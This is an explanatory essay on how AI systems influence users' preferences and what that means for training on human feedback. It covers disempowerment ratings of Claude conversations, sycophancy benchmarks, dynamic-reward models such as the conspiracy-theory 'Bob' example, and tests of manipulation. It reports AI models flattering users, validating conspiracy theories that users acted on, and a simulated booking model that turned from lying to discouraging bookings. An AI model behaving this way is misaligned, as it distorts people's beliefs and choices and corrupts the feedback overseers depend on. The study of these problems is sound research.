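Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated each conversation for its disempowerment potential, meaning its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the model's, or lead the user to act against their own values. More than 95% of the ratings fell within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

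Severe cases were rare. The potential for false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic puts the severe rates at about one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, and about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would still amount to 76,000 conversations daily.

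The ratings matter more for training. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. If users had noticed these features and disliked them, the ratings should have been lower.

Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs, often expressions of regret, that the user had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users, for example, had sent a message that Claude drafted and come back to say it didn't sound like them. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Approval can therefore reflect influence that people regret, provided they return to the same conversation and say so. It is a much worse indicator of false beliefs, because people who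 hold one judge the answer while still believing it.

The study can't establish that Claude's influence caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from people who don't. The pattern held within each subject area, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

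Sharma and colleagues offer another reading, that many people may have a robust desire to defer. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, since children defer to their parents and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else decides. Anthropic stresses that users asked for these answers, with questions like "what should I do?", and rarely resisted them. If they are right, the clicks measured a real preference. Developers would still have to decide whether that preference is a good reason to train a model to tell people what to do.

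Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. The sharp rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't conclude that the models caused it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. People may also have had fewer ordinary failures to report as the models got better at basic tasks, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the sample.

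To test whether training would reward disempowering answers, the researchers used a preference model, their term for a reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 3,600 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers and kept the 360 that did so most effectively. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers for each conversation, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large groups of them. As the groups grew, the share of disempowering answers among those selected changed little. For comparison, the researchers repeated the test with one selector that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always chose them.

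A reward model built from more than user approval neither favoured nor discouraged disempowering answers, which is better news than the raw clicks would suggest. It still sometimes chose a disempowering answer when a better one was available. The grading was noisy, and 360 artificial conversations selected for difficulty are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

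If people mostly reward agreement, preference data gives models an incentive to flatter them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, found that the preference for agreement was weaker and less consistent than that. They used a language model to score answers in three public datasets on how far each endorsed what the user had said, and whether the user's claim deserved it. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public compared answers from two models. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

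The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. People also favoured agreement when the user was right, which is what a developer would want. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly preferred answers that endorsed mistaken claims about morality or relationships. Its voters are ordinary users, so this fits Shapira's conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

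These results count against the idea that human feedback generally teaches flattery, but the incentive could still do harm because training can magnify a weak preference. Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. If agreement alone explained that, which the study doesn't show, the more agreeable answer would score about 0.35 higher, and training with a β of 0.25 would roughly quadruple its odds. The researchers didn't train a model on these datasets.

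AI judges can reward agreement too. Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or AI oversight, which could avoid annotators' biases. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write marking instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, some of its instructions were to reward answers that "validate their views". They trained a small model on 20 sets of instructions that each promoted a value, and separately on 20 sets that promoted its opposite. Models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to promote the opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, it went in both directions.

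### Whether newer models flatter less

Developers have known about the problem since at least the GPT-4o episode, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models. Independent tests from 2026 produced different results depending on what they measured.

The strongest sign of progress comes from *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which tested how 106 models react when a user turns a neutral question into a leading one. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with the leading version, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Claude 3 Haiku agreed 7 points more often, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed 39 points less often. Newer models in the same family generally resisted more, but they are also more capable, and the study can't separate the effects of recency and capability. A 39-point drop is also an imperfect success, because the leading wording doesn't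 change the facts and a model that ignored it would agree equally often with both versions.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations for and against the user's position in the first responses of models up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more considerations for the user's position than against it, and the balance had not significantly improved or worsened since 2024.

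Recent models are also still sycophantic in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them and recorded sycophantic failures in 26% of cases for Grok 4.6, 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut the figure to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The same instruction made the models colder, and failures on the study's measure of coldness rose from 1% to 16% for GPT-6 Astra and from 6% to 42% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flattery is therefore fairly easy to suppress, but doing so also removes some of what people like about warm answers.

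None of these tests can show how much of the remaining sycophancy comes from training on approval, because developers don't publish versions of their models trained without it. A falling sycophancy score can also be misleading. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when it was endorsed by the user and when it was endorsed by a source described as reliable. Models that adopted the user's position less often also tended to adopt the source's position less often, so some of them may have become less responsive to endorsements in general rather than better at judging which ones to trust.

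## When preferences change, which ones should a model be trained on?

The woman who uses an assistant to write to her sister would at first have preferred that it ask her what she wants to say, but a year later she would choose the finished message. Even if both labels are accurate and she agreed to their use, the developer still has to decide which one the model should follow.

People also change their answers without AI influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time on average. They did so more often when the case was hard. Some of this was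 inconsistency within a single session rather than change over time.

The researchers found signs that people's preferences changed for different reasons. Some people came to weigh fewer facts about each patient, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness, but it is often impossible to tell which has happened from the choices alone. They ask whether a system should align with the earlier preference, the later one or neither. That question is harder to answer when the AI may have caused the change.

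### A model in which the person changes

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function stays the same throughout, so it can't represent a person whose preferences change.

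Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, remove that restriction. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how the person scores an action, including wants, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The AI's actions can change the person as well as the world, according to the probabilities

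T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same action can therefore get two different scores. The woman's reward function gives handing over a finished message a low score in the first month and a high score a year later.

In this model, an AI influences a person if their cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The definition of an influenced preference uses a similar comparison.

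Preference changes cause no difficulty when every version of the person would want the AI to act the same way. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under the preferences the person would have in each cognitive state they could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes or remains a believer. If it does nothing, he stays in or returns to his natural state. Here is how each version of Bob scores the two options.

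| Whose standards | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original standards | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's standards as a believer | 100 | −100 |

Bob initially doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he wants to see them even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both his earlier and later preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

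Suppose the developer scores each step by the standards Bob has at that moment. Over one step, showing him a conspiracy theory earns −100 and doing nothing earns 10. Over two steps, showing him theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it earns 100 compared with 30, and the gap grows by 90 with each further step, so the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

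Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and a predictable, irreversible change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the continuing gain eventually outweighs the one-time loss from the change.

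The believer's pleasure means that the AI has done Bob a favour only if we can add up scores from different times and compare the scores of different selves. Philosophers and economists dispute whether we can do either. The original Bob can't protect himself by objecting more strongly, either. He could score the first conspiracy theory at −100,000 to outweigh the believer's later approval, but the believer could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

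In another of their examples, the influence is harder to defend. Suppose an action makes someone give higher scores. Before it, she scores the action at 0 and being left alone at 5. Afterwards, she scores them at 20 and 25. She would rather be left alone in both cases. Yet over two steps, influencing her once and then leaving her alone totals 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving her alone throughout totals only 5 + 5 = 10. Adding up satisfaction at each step can therefore favour an action that the person opposes both before and after it. A chatbot could raise its score in the same way by making its users easier to please.

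### Keeping the starting preferences

A developer could avoid rewarding the AI for Bob's conversion by using only his starting preferences. This protects him if he starts out in his natural state. But if he is already a believer when the developer records his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the AI would draw him back in, even though he would then want it to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

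They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If the developer trains the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over long conversations, it may encourage the same patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Collecting new labels won't necessarily solve the problem, because someone whom the AI has kept in a bad state may ask to stay there.

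A whole society's values can change too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that developers may treat one set of values as a permanent target, even though values shift between generations or when circumstances change abruptly. Personalised assistants can make the same mistake with individual users by treating their current preferences as permanent.

Using the starting preferences doesn't even guarantee that the AI will leave the person as he was. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows this ambition pushes him into poetry. He then finds that he hates the life, which he scores at −10 per step, but the AI keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

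### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that each count a person's preferences differently. They devised the constrained objective and the last one in the table, and the other six roughly match existing methods or proposals.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they give higher scores later |
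| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Ignores earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even over one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in a bad starting point, or makes the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on changes for the better that only the AI could bring, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
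| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Can rule out almost everything except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Makes the AI less capable and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which set is correct |
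| Pareto unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | Those of every version of the person | Often permits only doing nothing |

Knowing people's true preferences would make it easier to choose which preferences to privilege, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that researchers can uncover them. Researchers would need either a complete account of how human judgement goes wrong or a way to put people in an ideal state of mind, fully informed and free of bias. There may also be no single set of true preferences.

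Which objective a training method resembles depends largely on when people give feedback. In ordinary RLHF, an annotator judges an answer after reading it, so the answer can influence his judgment. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward, which would explain why flattery or a confident tone can raise the rating of even a single answer. Training on ratings that users give a whole conversation when it ends also resembles final reward. If users click after every reply and the developer trains the model to maximise total clicks over the conversation, the method is closer to real-time reward. If the developer learns what someone wants only once and then trains the model on long simulated conversations, the method resembles initial reward.

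These matches are loose. Ordinary RLHF also resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as one step, because training usually rewards only the next reply. The comparison also assumes that the system can detect a person's cognitive state and that people in the same state change in the same way. In practice, a reward model is trained on judgements from many people in many states and blends them in a way nobody deliberately chose. Suppose the woman gives feedback ten times as often in her second year with the assistant as in her first. If the developer counts every click equally, her later preferences will get ten times the weight just because she uses the product more.

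The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function and how the AI's actions change it. In practice, developers would have to estimate both, but better estimates wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two Bobs.

### Improvement by every standard

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, avoids choosing between selves by giving each of them a veto. A policy passes only if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as doing nothing. In symbols, where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards of cognitive state θ,

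EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making things worse for another.

This works well for Taylor, a hypothetical person who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the future cook and Taylor the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think staying undecided is worst, as Taylor does now. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

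It works less well for Bob. Every conspiracy theory the AI shows him replaces a 10 with a −100 by his original standards, so only doing nothing passes. As Kanwal and Tran point out, doing nothing always passes the test, which makes the objective highly conservative. Each further version of the person adds another set of preferences that could rule an action out. A correct train time would probably suit every version of a user, but advice on whether to leave a marriage almost certainly wouldn't.

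Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They suggest that if nothing an AI could do would pass, its designers might reconsider whether to build it. That seems reasonable for a system that spreads conspiracy theories, but less so for a tutor or a therapy app, since people use these partly because they want to change.

It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a chatbot. It could mean refusing to answer, giving a plain answer, or never having existed, in which case the user might have asked a friend. Carroll and colleagues admit that this baseline is hard to define. In their news feed example, they treat ordinary news as the default and call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

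### When the change is welcome

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change Diana in the same pattern. Any objective that uses only this information must therefore treat the two cases alike. An AI that maximizes real-time reward gets Diana off the couch but also makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, while one that maximizes initial reward leaves both as they are. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, though Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her could be paternalistic if she has good reason to want some peace.

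An obvious objection is that the model leaves out relevant facts. The conspiracy theories may be false, and Diana may have signed up for a trainer because she knows what she is like when she is tired. A designer who added these facts could tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues reply that nobody could collect every relevant fact for an assistant that deals with all kinds of situations. Their conclusion is still limited, because further facts might settle which changes are legitimate. But they do show that people's scores, and the way those scores change, aren't enough to settle it. This matters for preference data because a label usually records a choice and very little about how the person came to make it.

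### Earlier and later selves

People face a similar problem when they make choices that will change what they care about, such as having a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that there is no rational basis for such choices. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposed making them by taking a weighted average of how one's different selves would value the outcome.

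For Bob, the result depends heavily on the weights. Let w be the weight on his original standards and 1 − w the weight on the standards he would have as a believer. Always showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100w + 100(1 − w) per step, and doing nothing is worth 10w − 100(1 − w). The two are equal when w is about 0.65. With equal weights, the AI should convert Bob, and because Diana's numbers are the same, it should also nudge her. A designer who wants to protect Bob but still nudge Diana has to give the earlier self more than about 65% of the weight in his case and less than that in hers. The reason for using different weights must come from outside the calculation, for example from whether the AI misled Bob.

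Pettigrew's theory is about people choosing for themselves, such as a person who gives more weight to her future self. A company that sets the weights is deciding for its users, and it may profit from choosing some weights over others. Carroll and colleagues also worry that someone who reconsiders the weights before each decision could end up with an inconsistent plan.

Another approach is to ask the person afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge may also change that judgement, as it does with Bob, who is glad to have become a believer. He suggested requiring people to approve both before and after the nudge. That protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, who objects beforehand. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as a generalisation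 of Pettigrew's test, which helps explain why both are so cautious.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise dividing a person into separate selves and weighing them against one another, because this leaves out what unites a person's life. The woman may have wanted to stay close to her sister throughout. If so, the developer could ask which kind of help serves that aim instead of choosing between her first-year and second-year labels. But she might also have come to care less about her sister, and the developer would then have to choose between her earlier and later aims.

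Carroll and colleagues think there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal for someone whose preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to weigh a person's different selves over time. But friends and teachers don't usually adjust their behaviour using millions of approval ratings, so it isn't clear how far the comparison applies to AI.

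### Limits on how an AI may change people

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, limits how an AI may change people's preferences. They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants and practical goals to long-term commitments and basic values. They track beliefs separately from preferences, and distinguish the AI's actions from the way its designers set up the interaction. That last distinction could help show, for example, whether a user changed because of what a chatbot said or because the interface kept displaying a rating prompt.

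The AI would try to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers, as when the woman's wish for quick messages works against her commitment to her sister.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how far the person, looking back at the end, would prefer a readily available alternative to what happened.
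- *Bounded influence* limits how much, and how quickly, the AI shifts someone's preferences.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that, on average, factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't grow.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the AI to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what the person wants.

Bounded influence has the most direct bearing on training. Kanwal and Tran compare the person's expected preferences at time t under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

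Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

Here d is some measure of distance between preferences. No single Δ(t) may exceed a maximum step, and the sum of Δ(t) over all times may not exceed a total budget B.

The constraints can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, which the scores alone couldn't. Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Bob, because once converted he is happy with the result. But if the conspiracy theories are false, epistemic integrity rules out converting him, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any false beliefs. The case of the woman who comes to prefer finished messages is harder, because her preference can change without any factual mistake. Protecting her would depend on the limits on conflict and influence, and Kanwal and Tran don't set values for either.

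They acknowledge that they leave much else unspecified, including how to separate the layers, how to measure distance and factual error, and which baseline to use. A baseline of no intervention makes sense when the worry is manipulation, but would be a poor standard for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. They don't test the framework on people or on a working AI system.

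The formula for bounded influence can also miss large changes because it compares averages. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to push someone far to the political left or far to the right. The average may not move, so the assistant would stay within its budget even though it was certain to change the person a great deal.

Preferences are also hard to measure, because the system has to infer them from the person's behaviour, feedback and language, all of which it may already have influenced. A randomised experiment can get around part of this problem. For example, Kirk and colleagues found a 5.8-point gap in interest in AI companionship between users of warm and cold chatbots. That gap roughly measures Δ for one preference on one day, with the cold chatbot as the baseline. The framework doesn't yet determine whether 5.8 points is too much.

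## At what point does an influenced preference stop being a legitimate training signal?

Kanwal and Tran's budget limits how far an AI system may move someone's preferences, but the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it was acceptable, because a sound argument can change a person's preferences more than a trick can. Appelbaum and colleagues instead look at how a choice came about, testing whether an influence on it was external, intentional, illegitimate and causal. They had medical research in mind, so applying their four conditions to AI models takes some interpretation.

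### External, causal and illegitimate influence

When a chatbot praises a man's plan to open a café, the praise is an external influence, and his hope that the plan will work is an internal one. The two often act together. In conversations with Claude that risked distorting users' beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that the model rarely invented facts and more often endorsed what users already believed or sounded certain about things nobody could know. The praise still counts as an external influence because it adds to the man's hope. A change that comes entirely from within, such as growing bored with long answers, doesn't count.

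The causal condition is already part of the definition of an influenced preference, but it is hard to check for a single label. In the earlier example, influence raised answer A's share from 70 votes in 100 to 80. Ten of the 80 votes for A therefore depend on the influence, but the data doesn't show which ten. A developer who threw out all 80 would lose 70 sound labels. Appelbaum and colleagues suggest asking research participants what made them enrol and looking into each influence they mention, but this is impractical for a thumbs-up. Developers can more realistically establish causation for groups, by comparing people who were exposed to the influence with people who weren't.

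Whether influence is legitimate depends on the influencer's role. A patient's wife, for example, may pressure him in ways his doctor may not. A salesperson may compliment a customer's taste, which most customers discount, but a financial adviser who compliments a ruinous plan has failed her client. A general-purpose assistant is closer to the adviser, since companies offer it as a source of help and people bring it problems they can't judge alone. Complimenting the same plan might be fine if the user and the assistant were writing a comic story together.

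An annotator's employer is also allowed to train her, correct her and show her a suggested label, so a pre-filled answer probably doesn't wrong her. But the label she submits may be worthless as an independent judgement. The four conditions can establish whether she chose voluntarily, but not whether her choice is useful to the developer.

### Intention when nobody meant it

Intention is the condition that fits AI worst, because Appelbaum and colleagues require another person to act deliberately to affect the choice. Some AI influence meets this requirement easily. If a company instructs its chatbot to promote certain books, as Salvi and colleagues did in their experiment, people intended the effect and used a model to produce it. Organisations can exert deliberate pressure too. Appelbaum and colleagues give the example of a hospital that sets an expectation that its patients will take part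 in research.

Flattery that emerges from training is different, because perhaps nobody at the company wanted it. On a strict reading, it is one of the circumstances, like poverty, that normally leave a choice voluntary. But a developer can change what its training rewards, while researchers can't end poverty before they recruit participants.

The developer's knowledge could substitute for intention. A company that has measured how much praising users raises its model's ratings, and trains on those ratings anyway, has made a deliberate choice with a foreseeable effect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate and only have to pursue an aim while being reckless about how they achieve it. That description fits a company that trains its model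 to win approval without checking how the model does so.

A developer's knowledge works less well as a test of data. It rewards developers for not looking, unless the standard is what they should have known. It also doesn't affect the quality of a label. If a user gave a thumbs-up on Monday entirely because of flattery, and the company learns this on Thursday, using the label becomes more blameworthy, but the label is no worse than it was. Some laws already don't require intent. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that manipulating a financial market must be intentional to be illegal in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

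Another substitute is the incentive that training creates. Informally, a model has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the model receives in training. Researchers can make this precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows connect the system's decisions to the things they affect and to the reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decision through that thing to its reward. In the café case, one path is

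praise → the man's mood → thumbs-up → reward

If an accountant who never met the man or saw the praise scored the forecast instead, no path would run through his mood.

A developer can draw such a diagram before releasing a model and without determining what goes on inside it. But as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out, an incentive is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A model may never discover the behaviour that would be rewarded, or it may manipulate people because it learned to imitate manipulative writing. Legitimate labels also often depend on beliefs that the model changed, as when a chatbot corrects a tenant's mistake about her lease and she gives it a thumbs-up. Even an incentive to change beliefs can be legitimate, since a maths tutor without one would be useless.

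The remaining substitute is behaviour that works as if it were intended. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They do not claim that such a system has a mind, and they still hold its designers responsible. They want to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful answer that a model gives once while trying out variations. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes a similar reading of the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques.

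This kind of intent is hard to detect. One definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues review requires that the system had alternatives and chose an action at least as good as any of them, judged by its own goals and model of the world. Nobody can yet reliably determine a language model's goals or its model of the world. A more practical test is to change what an action achieves and see whether the system adapts. If flattery stopped raising ratings and the model found another way to win approval, that would suggest it had been using flattery to get approval.

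Similarly, in Williams and colleagues' simulated booking service, filtering out the model's lies led it to talk users out of booking instead. The finished model may not have planned anything while it talked. It adapted during training, so any functional intent arguably belongs to the cycle of answering, rating and retraining, which the developer runs.

For training data, the test could reasonably replace intention with a requirement that the influence regularly result from a process that the developer controls and that rewards such influence. Flattery from a model trained on clicks can meet this standard, but a stray compliment doesn't. A developer could use the incentive to decide which labels to examine, and the model's adaptation as evidence that the influence is systematic. What the developer knew would then matter mainly for blame. Appelbaum and colleagues might well object that this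 is no longer their test, because it doesn't require a person who means to control the choice.

### True information and openness

The replacement still leaves illegitimacy undefined. Appelbaum and colleagues rely on generally accepted moral norms, but few such norms exist for how a chatbot may change what someone wants. Developers also can't avoid the question by trying to prevent all change. Ammann, in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor hinder legitimate change.

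If someone changed her mind because of true information and good reasons, that is an obvious but imperfect sign that the change was legitimate. True statements can mislead. In an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues, a speaker who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real recent crashes. Influence can also be acceptable without adding information. A graphic warning about smoking may tell a smoker nothing new, yet it isn't clearly manipulative.

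Better information can't settle every case either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system might infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about their values. They distinguish this from genuine value change, in which drift, choice or a transforming experience shifts even a person's informed preferences. The later preferences are no more rational than the earlier ones. The woman who now wants finished messages for her sister may have changed in this way.

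Another possible criterion is whether the influence is open. Carroll, Chan and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her. They call influence she knows about persuasion if she meaningfully accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and tests an interface that discloses it to people during a conversation.

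Disclosure doesn't always help people resist. In the bookshop experiment, warnings and "Sponsored" labels had no significant effect on how often a persuasive chatbot succeeded. Hidden influence can also be harmless, as when a tutor gives a discouraged student an easier problem without telling him why. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accordingly treats covertness as a useful but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

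AI makes openness harder, because a model's designers may not know how it persuades people and so can't tell users. Researchers can't rely on asking users what they noticed either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that asking people whether a system changed their behaviour may itself prompt them to say yes.

### What people want to become

People can have preferences about what to prefer and about how their preferences form. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two, calling the first meta-preferences and the second preference-change preferences. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes and welcome a course that helps her quit, but object to subliminal messages with the same effect. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people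 can't properly understand why they have the preferences it leaves them with.

This approach handles Diana and her AI trainer well, because if she asked for the nudges, they are part of her own plan to change herself. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and factor the answer into its recommendations. They add that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of the answers.

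Ammann proposes judging a preference change by how far people direct it themselves and can slow it, stop it or change course. If someone suspects there is more to jazz than he can hear and keeps listening until he loves it, the change is legitimate. It wouldn't be if a cult had drilled the same harmless taste into him. If a video service had kept recommending jazz until he became obsessed, the case would fall somewhere in between. This test is better than judging the new preference by its content, but Ammann presents it as a starting point, and being able to stop can't be essential. Having a child changes what parents care about, and they can't reverse that change halfway, yet their love for the child is legitimate.

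An AI system can also influence what people want to become. Sharma and colleagues found users who told Claude that it knew better than they did and asked its permission for basic decisions. Some may have wanted such a relationship from the start. But if months of use made someone want to defer to Claude, that desire is poor evidence that the use was good for her.

Another possible test is what a user would want with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions already depends on meta-preferences, because some people feel that their truest preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones. They also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

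### Later endorsement and signs of distortion

If we ask someone like Bob afterwards whether he is glad he changed, we can't rely on his answer, because the influence produced his approval. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and these users then acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most expressed continued belief in the theories rather than regret.

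Kanwal and Tran's version of later endorsement has the same weakness, though they mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period. A longer period helps if the influence wears off, but not if the person talks to the same model throughout. Regret can also mislead, since someone may regret sending a frank letter because it went badly, even though it expressed exactly what she values.

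Sharma and colleagues wrote instructions for distinguishing distorted values from legitimately developed ones in real conversations. Signs of distortion include users agreeing uneasily ("I guess you're right") and later disowning the view, feeling talked into a moral position, and resenting that they left a judgement to the AI. Signs of legitimate development include pushing back, feeling clarity or relief, and reaching a view that fits one's deeper commitments. Someone who has developed a value is more likely to say "I've decided" than "you convinced me".

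Under the instructions, a case counts as actual distortion only if the user adopted a value from the conversation and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. General doubts about one's values don't count, nor do changes caused by a therapist or religious community. The researchers detected no such case in the main sample of 1.5 million conversations. They don't treat this as evidence that it never happened, since people may regret something without returning to say so, or may never notice the change.

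More fundamentally, the test can only find influence that has partly failed, because the person must have recovered enough to object. Someone whom a model had changed completely might show the listed signs of healthy development by feeling clear, relieved and fully in charge of her new view.

Developers can learn even less from a record of choices than from a conversation. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, it was often impossible to tell from choices alone whether a change came from reflection or tiredness. The difference matters because giving recent choices more weight suits a considered change, while tiredness calls for training that tolerates random errors. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

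These marks of legitimacy fail in different cases, so they are more useful together. Checking the facts exposes the conspiracy theory even if the person who believes it would later endorse that belief. Asking what someone wanted beforehand can distinguish Diana's trainer from an unwelcome nag, which fact-checking cannot do.

### Five cases

A developer with a doubtful label can keep it, reduce its weight, ask the person again under better conditions (re-elicitation), or exclude it. Reducing the weight helps only if other labels are sounder. Suppose 100 people who were flattered choose answer A 80% of the time, and 100 who weren't choose it 70% of the time. The combined rate is 75%. Halving the weight of the flattered group lowers it to about 73%. If every label came from flattered people, halving the weights would leave the rate at 80%.

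The treatments below are judgements that follow from the arguments so far, not rules that any of the cited researchers have proposed.

| Case | How it fits the four conditions | Treatment | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
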